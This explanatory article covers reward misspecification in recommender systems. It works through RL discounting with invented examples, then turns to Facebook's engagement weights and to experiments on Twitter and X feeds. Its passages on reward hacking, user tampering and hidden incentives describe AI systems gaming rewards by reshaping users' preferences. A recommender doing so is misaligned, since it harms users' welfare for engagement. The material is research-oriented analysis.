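# Reward misspecification in reinforcement-learning content recommendation: engagement, compulsive use and disinformation

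## How a recommender can learn the wrong goal

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees, and in what order. Social networks use recommender systems to fill feeds, video services to pick the next clip, and news sites to arrange articles. Companies usually judge these choices by engagement, meaning measured user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. This behaviour is plentiful and easy to record, but it is an imperfect guide to what people value. For example, someone can watch videos until two in the morning and wish the next day that they had gone to bed.

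Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and feedback to maximise total reward over time. Engineers define the reward, a number that in recommendation often measures engagement or retention (whether and how soon users come back). Critics worry that such a system may raise its reward by changing its users instead of serving them better, and they connect this worry with two harms in particular, compulsive use and misinformation. Compulsive use is use that a person wants to reduce but has trouble reducing; the term implies no clinical diagnosis. Misinformation is false or misleading content, called disinformation when someone spreads it with intent to deceive. Neither harm requires RL, so the role RL plays depends largely on how a given recommender works.

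### From billions of items to one screen

Google's developer course on recommendation systems describes a common design with three stages. In the first, candidate generation, a fast model narrows the catalogue to a smaller pool (on YouTube, from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands). A slower, more precise model then scores the pool and selects the ten or so items to show. Finally, a re-ranking step removes items the user has explicitly disliked, ranks fresher ones higher and can add variety.

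Engineers state the system's goal most plainly when they decide how to score content. Google's *Scoring*, a page of the same course, gives the example of a model that uses a user's history, language and country, along with features of a video, to predict the probability that the user will watch it. The system then sorts the pool by that prediction. The page compares machine learning to a "mischievous genie" that will learn whatever objective it is given, and it mentions click-bait and overly long content as hazards in choosing one. It also warns that people click less on items lower down the screen. The logs a recommender learns from therefore reflect its own earlier choices as well as its users' tastes.

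### Supervised ranking, bandits and reinforcement learning

In supervised ranking, a model uses past data to predict a user's reaction to each item, and the system sorts the items by a score based on those predictions. X, formerly Twitter, says its For You feed predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement with each post and scores the post by a weighted combination of those probabilities. (PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, dates the release of the code to 20 January 2026.) Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a share counts 10. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a share then scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A false post with the same probabilities gets the same score unless somebody adds a term for accuracy. The score also includes no prediction of what the user will do next week.

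A bandit algorithm learns by showing an item and observing the response to that item alone. It balances trying uncertain items against repeating successful ones. A contextual bandit also takes information about the user into account. Both kinds credit an item only with the immediate response and ignore anything that happens afterwards.

Reinforcement learning brings in the afterwards. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a 2022 paper on how recommendations move tastes, gives the standard definition. There is a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state. In recommendation the state is the user's present condition, so far as the system has information about it; the action is an item or a list of items; the reward might be minutes watched.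 The transition function describes how people change after seeing what they see. A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action given the state. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in *If We Succeed* (2022), an RL system receives a reward function and a discount factor and learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, that sum is

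r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a minute of watching at the next visit counts for 0.9 of a minute now, and a minute ten visits ahead for about 0.35. With γ at 0 only the present reward counts, and researchers call the system myopic.

The designers' choice of horizon also affects how an RL system behaves. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, observe that a self-driving car tasked with keeping to a lane will behave very differently from one tasked with crossing a city, even if both aim to minimise travel time. They also distinguish feedback within an RL system, where the policy responds to the state and improves with data from its own past actions, from what they call exogenous feedback. Their example is a news recommender that maximises clicks. Its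 designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors notice what gets exposure and begin to write headlines to match. The reward has no term for the harm caused by this change in the news.

### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward a system receives and the outcome its designers or users want. It can lead to reward hacking, in which the system earns a high reward in a way that defeats what the reward was meant to measure. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) recounts a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded an RL agent for collecting points, assuming that this amounted to winning the race. The agent learned to increase its score by driving in circles and knocking over targets, and it never finished the race.

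A recommender's reward depends on how a person responds to what it shows. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that a recommender can raise engagement by influencing a user's preferences and mood. The user then gives positive feedback to things that do them no good. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the recommender showed them. User tampering is the narrower case in which an RL recommender changes a user's opinions or preferences as a means to more engagement later. Researchers have so far produced user tampering in simulation.

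Whether an engagement reward is misspecified depends on whose goals we consider. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish rewards that fail to express what the designers meant from rewards that express it well enough but harm other people, and they use social media as an example of the second kind. They note that a company can gain engagement because people find more that they enjoy or because people see more provocative and divisive material. If both earn the same money, the comparison with the boat race is weaker, because the game's designers wanted the boat to finish, whereas a company may be content with either kind of engagement. Usually it will not be entirely content, because users who regret the time they spent may leave, but that is a claim about business and needs its own evidence.

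Users' preferences are hard to measure. Economists call preferences revealed when they infer them from people's choices, and stated when people report them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that both kinds have drawbacks. Russell illustrates the problem with inferring preferences from choices using a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that treated every move as a rational expression of preference might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

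### Two videos and a habit

An invented example shows how the horizon and the reward interact. A recommender shows one of two videos at each visit, and its reward is the number of minutes watched. A casual user watches video V for 10 minutes or video A for 8. Each showing of A has a 20 per cent chance of permanently turning a casual user into a habitual one. After that, every visit lasts 20 minutes, whichever video the recommender shows.

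A myopic system, with a discount factor of 0, compares 10 minutes with 8 and shows V. Now set the discount factor to 0.9. Always showing V earns 10 minutes at every visit, and the discounted sum of a constant is that constant divided by 1 − γ, so the policy is worth 10 / 0.1 = 100 minutes. By the same rule a user who is already habitual is worth 20 / 0.1 = 200. Let W be the worth of always showing A to a user who is still casual. That user watches 8 minutes now, and by the next visit has become habitual with probability 0.2 or is still casual with probability 0.8:

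W = 8 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × W)

This simplifies to W = 44 + 0.72W, so W is 44 / 0.28, or about 157 minutes. The planning system gives up two minutes today for a one-in-five chance of ten extra minutes at every later visit, which is a good trade on these numbers. For any discount factor γ below 1, always showing V is worth 10 / (1 − γ), and always showing A is worth (8 − 4γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − 0.8γ)). Both equal 20 minutes at γ = 0.5. With the same videos, user and reward, V is the better policy when γ is below 0.5, and A is better when γ is above it.

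So far nothing makes A bad. Suppose, then, that each visit also has a value to the user, which the system does not record. A casual visit spent on V is worth +1 and one spent on A is worth 0. For habitual visits take two versions of the story. In one, the habit is a compulsion and each visit is worth −1. In the other, A has opened up a new interest, as the first dull lessons on an instrument sometimes do, and each visit is worth +2. The same method, with the same discount factor of 0.9, gives these totals:

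| Discounted total | Always V | Always A |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 100 | about 157 |
| Welfare if the habit is a compulsion | 10 | about −6.4 |
| Welfare if the habit is a new interest | 10 | about 12.9 |

An RL system that maximises minutes chooses A in both versions, which helps the user in one and harms them in the other. The logs are identical, with the same videos, the same 8-minute visits and the same jump to 20. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two versions, because both produce it with the same probabilities. The missing information has to come from another source, perhaps a survey, or a field experiment that measures how much of their use people would rather do without.

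A shorter horizon does not fix the reward either. A myopic system avoids harmful changes to users, such as the compulsion, but it also misses beneficial ones, such as the new interest, and leaves that user with 10 when 12.9 was available.

The example assumes that the system already knows what A does, but a real system would have to learn it. Whittlestone and colleagues note that days or weeks may pass between a recommendation and the user's response, and that an RL agent may have taken thousands of actions before a reward arrives, with no easy way to tell which of them produced it. A recommender might therefore go years without learning that showing a habit-forming video would increase its reward.

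### Having an effect and having an incentive

Every recommender influences the people who use it, whatever its policy, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They cite work in which even myopic systems push users in systematically undesirable directions. Such influence does not by itself show that training favoured a system because of it.

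Both the myopic and the planning system can produce habitual users, but only the planning system chooses A because of the habit. If a casual user watches A for 11 minutes instead of 8, the myopic system shows A every time, and its users become habitual after five showings on average. It would still show A without the 20 per cent chance of forming a habit, because 11 minutes is more than 10. In the original example, removing that chance makes the planning system switch to V, because A is then worth 80 minutes against V's 100.

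Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for this problem. They consider a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Such a system can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict, and in many cases they would call the second method cheating. In their terms, an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner that, given enough capacity and experience, would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from a learner that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the two-video example, the incentive to show A for the sake of the habit is present throughout. It is hidden from a learner with a discount factor of 0 and revealed to one with a discount factor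 of 0.9, but whether the system pursues it depends on the data.

Changing how a learner is trained can accidentally expose it to hidden incentives, as Krueger and colleagues found with two deliberately simple tests. In one, a supervised learner predicted a pair of random numbers that average zero. The intended answer was zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step, which reduced later errors. The other test put an RL agent into a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, where cooperation brings only future rewards. The agent had a discount factor of 0, so it was meant to ignore those rewards. Standard supervised training behaved as intended, while Q-learning, a common RL method, sometimes failed the second test. Failures became frequent when the researchers added population-based training, without changing the measure of performance. This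 method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. It compares learners by their results at the end of an interval, so it can favour a learner for effects that no single training step would credit.

Their experiments concern algorithms, but the same arithmetic applies when people do the selecting. A company whose recommenders are all myopic might test a variant that always shows A, in the original 8-minute version, against one that always shows V, and keep whichever collects more minutes. A user who sees A watches 8 minutes on average at the first visit, 10.4 at the second and about 12.3 at the third. The total is 30.7 minutes, against 30 for V, so any trial of three visits or more favours A. The company then ends up with the habit-forming policy even though none of its software plans ahead. To rule out an incentive to change users,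 one would therefore want to know how a platform chooses between versions, as well as whether it uses supervised ranking.

Ward and colleagues go further and argue that the incentive exists even in a single interaction. People read a post before they decide whether to like it, so the post can affect that decision by making them more emotional. I think this argument is mostly compatible with that of Krueger and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. They hold that a myopic learner has no incentive to shift its users because the benefit only comes later.

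Krueger and colleagues consider a system's future users, while Ward and colleagues consider a reader's state at the moment of the click. With a discount factor of zero, a system gains nothing from influencing future users, but it can still gain from agitating current ones.

The distinction also separates the proposed remedies. Some researchers would penalise a recommender for moving preferences too far from a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues suggest using the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations. Ward and colleagues object that such a penalty gives the system an incentive to stop people from developing new interests. Their alternative, the path-specific objective, scores each choice by the feedback that an uninfluenced user would have given. In the two-video example, it counts minutes as though the user stayed casual for ever, so V scores higher. In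 the 11-minute variant, A scores higher and the users become habitual anyway. Ward and colleagues concede this kind of weakness, saying that the method does not address feedback loops that arise without an incentive.

### Russell's claim about clicks and extremism

Stuart Russell gives the best-known statement of this worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that social media algorithms typically maximise the probability that a user clicks on what they see. He argued that changing users' preferences to make them more predictable achieves this better than showing them what they like, because the algorithm can then choose items they are likely to click. In his account, people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to move users towards the extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell repeated the argument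 in his BBC Reith Lectures, but Computing's *Social media*, an article reporting on them, describes a different reward, which is keeping the user on the platform for as long as possible.

Russell's argument has several steps, and each could fail. Predictability alone doesn't produce clicks, since a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable. Russell must also assume that people with extreme views click reliably, that the platform has plenty for them to click on, and that the system gains from its effect on users. His example is click prediction, which need not involve RL. Training a supervised model on past clicks does not reward it for making next month's users easier to predict. The description of an algorithm that learns to modify its environment is a much better fit for a long-horizon RL system or a selection process like the one Krueger and colleagues studied.

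Sceptics may add that changing a person's politics is slow and uncertain, whereas showing them something they will click today earns a reward at once. The two-video example partly supports this objection. With a discount factor of 0.9, A remains the better policy only if each showing has more than about a 2.2 per cent chance of creating the habit. That threshold is low, so even a weak effect is enough to create an incentive, but it is much less clear that a system could detect so weak an effect in noisy data.

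Extreme material may also spread simply because it gets clicks. In an online discussion titled *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one participant proposed testing Russell's explanation by asking whether training would still select a model that shows as much extreme political content if that content did not make people more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because such content also does well in the short term. This is the same test as removing the habit from video A, and it remains a thought experiment on real platforms.

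If extreme viewing rose, it could still be unclear whether individual users had changed. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts users with extreme views and drives moderates away, so the average user becomes more extreme although no individual's views have changed. They contrast this with changes in a given person's interests, and cite evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate afterwards. The recommender may also have become better at finding what people already liked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* says more generally that it is hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

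Whittlestone and colleagues used Russell's claim in 2021 to illustrate how rewards can harm people outside the designer's view. They also warned that deep RL, which combines RL with neural networks, could be deliberately misused to learn which messages are most persuasive to each individual, making disinformation more effective. These were warnings about what might happen. They said deep RL was not yet widely used, although they listed Facebook's notifications among its early applications. A year later, Carroll and colleagues reported a sharp rise in interest in RL for recommendation, with notable work from YouTube and Meta, and wrote that the degree of manipulative influence in practice had not yet been measured. Whittlestone and colleagues had suggested that regulators find ways to mandate transparency about where recommender systems use deep RL. Without that transparency, outsiders who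 see a feed full of extreme or habit-forming material have little means of telling whether the system planned for that effect or only sorted items by predicted clicks.

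## Facebook and X: misinformation and division under supervised ranking

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered its News Feed, the personalised list of posts users see when they open the site. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that the company would prioritise posts that start conversations between people. It would find them by predicting which posts each user might want to interact with. Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

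This system used supervised learning to rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with no reward for changing users over time. The complaints that followed were still similar to Russell's, and included angrier politics and more falsehood.

### What Facebook counted as meaningful

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was meant to improve users' well-being, even though he expected them to spend less time on the site. He argued that interacting with others was better for them than passively watching video. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents they reviewed for The Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

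Facebook then had to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. It put together the first version of the measure in just over a month, CNN reported, citing an internal note from December 2017. According to the note, staff had asked how they could use rigorous research to set the weights in so little time. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that significant research had gone into the measure and that the company had tested various versions before launch.

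Hagey and Horwitz report that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It measured its success in these points and organised the feed to produce as many as possible.

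This example uses two invented posts, a friend's photo of a new baby and a false claim that the local hospital is about to close. The percentages below are the predicted chances that a particular user will react in each way, and the example leaves out the multipliers.

| Reaction | Points | Baby photo | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% → 0.20 | 6% → 0.30 |
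| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 2% → 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% → 0.30 | 4% → 1.20 |
| Score | | 0.725 | 1.65 |

The photo is four times as likely as the false claim to get a like, yet it scores less than half as much. Comments account for most of the difference in score, and a comment earns 30 points whether the writer is congratulating the parents or insulting the hospital's managers. Someone who tends to correct false claims is likely to comment on this one, so it ranks higher in that person's feed.

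The points did better for Facebook's business than for the aim that Zuckerberg had announced. Tests in August 2018 found that time on the site had fallen, as he had predicted, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. One memo said that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told data scientists that the quality of their feeds had got worse.

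### Counting people further down the chain

Facebook also predicted what would happen after a reshare. A term that staff called downstream MSI moved a post up a user's feed if the model expected people to comment on it or share it as it passed from one person to the next. Facebook does not publish its formula, but a simplified version gives the idea. Suppose every reshare puts a post in front of 20 more people, who react with the same probabilities as the first viewer. Viewers of the false claim reshare it 2 per cent of the time, so each one leads on average to 0.4 further viewers, each of those to another 0.4, and so on. The expected points along the whole chain are

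1.65 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 1.65 / (1 − 0.4) = 2.75

For the photo, each viewer leads to only 0.1 further viewers, and the total is 0.725 / 0.9, or about 0.81. The false claim used to score 2.3 times as much as the photo and now scores 3.4 times as much. If each reshare reached 50 people, every viewer of the false claim would lead to one more, and the sum would have no limit. (Real chains run out of people.)

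This looks like the discounted sum of rewards in reinforcement learning, with 0.4 in place of the discount factor, but it sums over other people instead of over one person's future. A habit that the first viewer will have next month adds nothing to the sum. The term therefore favours posts that spread, but gives no extra weight to posts for changing the reader.

In memos that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Facebook's researchers called misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019, one data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Early tests indicated that weakening the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Another internal proposal would have removed the term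 for all posts in countries that Facebook considered at risk, because the company's software missed too many civic posts there. The proposal cited "proven effects on misinformation". Another employee commented that the data linking reshare depth to misinformation appeared to cover only the United States.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed a broader version to Zuckerberg in 2020. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but the company would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. The company was thus using MSI to choose between ranking systems as well as to rank posts, so the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues studied could arise here too.

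### The angry reaction

In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to trace the weight Facebook's ranking gave to the angry-face reaction. From 2017 every emoji reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook lowered this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

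Users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. But in 2019 data scientists found that it was much more common on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, and toxic political posts. Its meaning was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public reply that people could click it to show that they disliked something, although a click made Facebook show them similar posts more often.

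In the example, the false claim would still score about 2.3 times as high as the photo after the final cut, because comments count for much more than reactions. If all reactions to the photo are "love", and five-sixths of those to the false claim are "angry" and the rest "sad", the September 2020 values give the photo 0.605 and the false claim 1.37, with all other points unchanged. Cutting the angry reaction would have more effect on posts that draw angry reactions but few comments.

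The change seems to have helped on the actual platform. Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these reductions were, and Facebook adjusted other signals at the same time, including one-character comments, which went from counting as much as 15 likes to counting for nothing. Still, the result suggests that part of the harm came from a weight that did not increase users' activity.

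Other repairs failed because scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. Facebook could demote a post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that its ranking was also changing what publishers produced. A BuzzFeed list about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

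Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In an April 2019 report, the researchers wrote that one Polish party estimated the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

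This is the exogenous feedback that Lambert and colleagues described. Someone at a political party's headquarters looks at last week's engagement numbers and writes a nastier post. This can happen without a model predicting that response, and whether or not it benefits the ranking system in the long run.

These accounts come from people with something at stake. BuzzFeed lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own tone. There was no comparison group of parties unaffected by the change. Provoking anger also worked before the change. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 report that highly political publishers were already especially good at it, and a 2019 report that the new ranking had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. The parties' accounts are hard to dismiss because they agree across several countries,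 but they don't show how much of the anger Facebook added.

A Facebook employee suggested another way in which ranking alters the network around a user. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes the employee's May 2018 presentation, titled "Is Ranking Good?" The employee answered "probably", since usage drops at once wherever Facebook turns ranking off. But the employee also argued that good ranking hides posts from friends with whom a user has little in common, so users can add more such friends without any drawback. Bad content then has more connections along which to spread. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the idea seems not to have gone beyond discussion.

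### Troll farms in the feeds of strangers

Publishers and political parties at least wanted to reach their own readers and voters. Engagement ranking also offered troll farms, organisations that post provocative material under false pretences, an audience that had never asked for their posts.

An internal Facebook report from 2019, which MIT Technology Review later obtained, described networks of pages run from Eastern Europe. The networks mainly targeted Christians, Black Americans and Native Americans, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021). They reached 140 million people a month, three-quarters of whom had never followed any of the pages, according to Boing Boing's *19 of the top 20 Facebook page for American Christians* (2021). Those people saw the posts because other users shared them or because Facebook's software put them in the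 feed.

A troll farm can benefit from the ranking formula without understanding it, by copying posts that have already drawn a lot of comments and publishing them again. Supervised ranking is vulnerable to this because a model trained on past reactions predicts that a copy of a successful post will also succeed.

The figure of 140 million measures reach, but people often quote it as a measure of persuasion. The total includes harmless posts as well as false ones, and the top Christian page in 2019 was called Be Happy Enjoy Life. Finding out whether the posts changed anyone's mind would require an experiment.

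### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

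A companion study by Guess's team similarly found that reshares amplified political news without detectably affecting beliefs or opinions. This is compatible with Facebook's internal finding that misinformation was common among reshares, since that finding concerned what people saw. But it is a reason for caution in inferring what people believe from what they see.

The simplest reading is that ranking has little influence on politics, but there are at least two others. Milli and colleagues point out that the design does not capture the effect of ranking on what people post. Users with a chronological feed still see posts from parties and publishers who write for everyone else's ranked feed. If the main harm came from changes in what parties post, as in the Polish example, switching a sample of users to a chronological feed would miss it. The other possibility is that ranking had already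 influenced users, and that turning it off for three months did not reverse the effect. Gauthier and colleagues later tested that idea on X.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Facebook's documents and the election experiments don't separate the effects of ranking from those of people's own choices very well. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. Milli and colleagues designed an audit of Twitter (now X) to separate these effects better.

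In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-working platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants rated every tweet from both sets, in random order and without knowing which set it came from. (The last point is an inference from the mixed order; nothing marked the tweets by source.)

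The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility to the other political side, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about that side after reading them. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger rose to 0.75 SD. The pattern was the same when a language model, GPT-4, labeled the tweets in place of the readers.

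Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so people appear to have responded to political tweets that they would have preferred not to see.

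Milli and colleagues then tried sorting by stated preferences. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. They kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, and tweets from the other side became rarer. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking. Asking people for their preferences can close the gap between what they click on and what they want to see, but some of them want to see their opponents insulted. The researchers got better results when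 they added a second goal to the ranking, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side.

The pool had only 20 tweets, about half of them chosen by engagement ranking, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A larger limitation is that they reported their feelings immediately after each tweet, and the study did not measure whether those feelings lasted.

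### Turning hostility up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for a more lasting effect. Their browser extension, which did not need X's cooperation, intercepted a participant's For You feed, sent it to a server and returned it in a new order within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four features counted as polarising.

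The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. The treatment groups saw an unchanged feed for three days, then more or fewer polarising posts for seven days. One group's extension pushed such posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure by 91 per cent compared with its control group. The other group's extension added polarising posts that suited the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and raised exposure by 23 per cent.

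Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. After a week, warmth was 2.1 degrees higher in the group with fewer polarising posts and 2.5 degrees lower in the group with more. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The 95 per cent confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first case), so the true effects could be much smaller. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because both experiments moved warmth in the expected direction. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in Science in November 2025, gives the shift as two points.

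The changes in mood were larger but shorter-lived. In answers to questions placed in the feed, anger was about 5 points lower in one treatment group and 5 points higher in the other, on a 100-point scale. But the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions.

Political posts got more engagement than other posts but, contrary to the usual account, polarising political posts did not get more than milder ones. Reducing the polarising posts also had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. If this holds generally, engagement ranking may promote hostility mostly by promoting politics. However, X's ranking had already selected these posts, presumably in part because it predicted that people would engage with them. A mild post that is selected this way is likely to be unusually engaging for a mild post, so comparing only selected posts can hide a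 difference that exists among all available posts. X would have to test the question on posts that its ranking rejected.

Piccardi and colleagues showed that the amount of hostile content in a feed can change how people feel about the other party. They did not compare the effects of X's ranking with those of no ranking, because everyone in the experiment started from the ranked feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

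Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

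Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on became 0.14 SD more engaged and 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of all questions about current issues. For instance, 25.2 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively.

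Switching the algorithm off showed people many more posts from news outlets but had no comparable effect on their political attitudes. The estimated effects were all within 0.04 SD of zero, and the sample was about three times as large, so a lack of data is not a good explanation for the difference.

The researchers' favoured explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. For You shows posts from accounts that a user does not follow. It showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and showed news organisations 58 per cent less often. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would now contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of the comparison group. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced. This may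 also explain the null result from the 2020 Meta experiment, although nobody has run the other half of that experiment on Facebook, in which the algorithm is switched on.

This mechanism doesn't need planning either. If a ranking that only predicts today's reactions shows a user a post from a lively activist account, and the user follows that account, tomorrow's feed changes. In the terms of the previous section, the ranking affects its users without necessarily having an incentive to do so.

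These findings have limitations. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the other group. Reweighting the sample to balance these traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may differ in ways the surveys did not record. Most participants reported their own compliance. The data on accounts followed cover only 556 of the people who had started on the chronological feed, and the shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. The conservative direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023.

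Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in feelings about the other party, but their extension removed nine-tenths of the most hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone. Switching between X's feeds changes the amount of entertainment, news and activism at once, and the effects on hostility may be small or may cancel out. Together the results suggest that opinions on current events change more easily than party loyalty, and that feelings about opponents change when an intervention deliberately targets hostile content.

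None of the three teams studying Twitter or X tested whether participants came to believe false claims. The best evidence on misinformation in this section is still Facebook's internal work, which concerns how often people saw misinformation.

### What X has published about its ranking

X has since replaced the system that these researchers studied. According to Milli and colleagues, the 2023 version predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for two minutes. The 2026 version makes all its predictions with a single model derived from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI.

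X describes two sources of posts. One contains posts from accounts that the user follows, and the other searches the whole platform for posts from everyone else. The second source lets a stranger's post reach someone who never asked for it, as troll farms' posts did on Facebook. X also says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature (a signal that engineers defined themselves) and most of its rules of thumb. The model infers relevance from users' past engagement. Engineers can still change the weights on its predictions, so X could still use the fix that Facebook applied to the angry reaction.

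PPC Land reported that Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code again every four weeks. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), an independent guide, dates a major update to 15 May, almost four months after the first release. The update added information about the user, such as followed topics and what the feed had already shown, and brand-safety signals, which advertisers use to avoid appearing beside certain posts.

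Published code shows what kind of scoring rule X uses, but not how X chose the weights or how the feed affects people. When Twitter released its earlier formula, a writer for the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the release as the first by a major platform, but complained that outsiders could not use the code to answer the questions they cared about most. For example, the effect of a higher score on a post's reach depends on how users respond, which only the company can measure, by running experiments on them.

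### Supervised ranking and reinforcement learning compared

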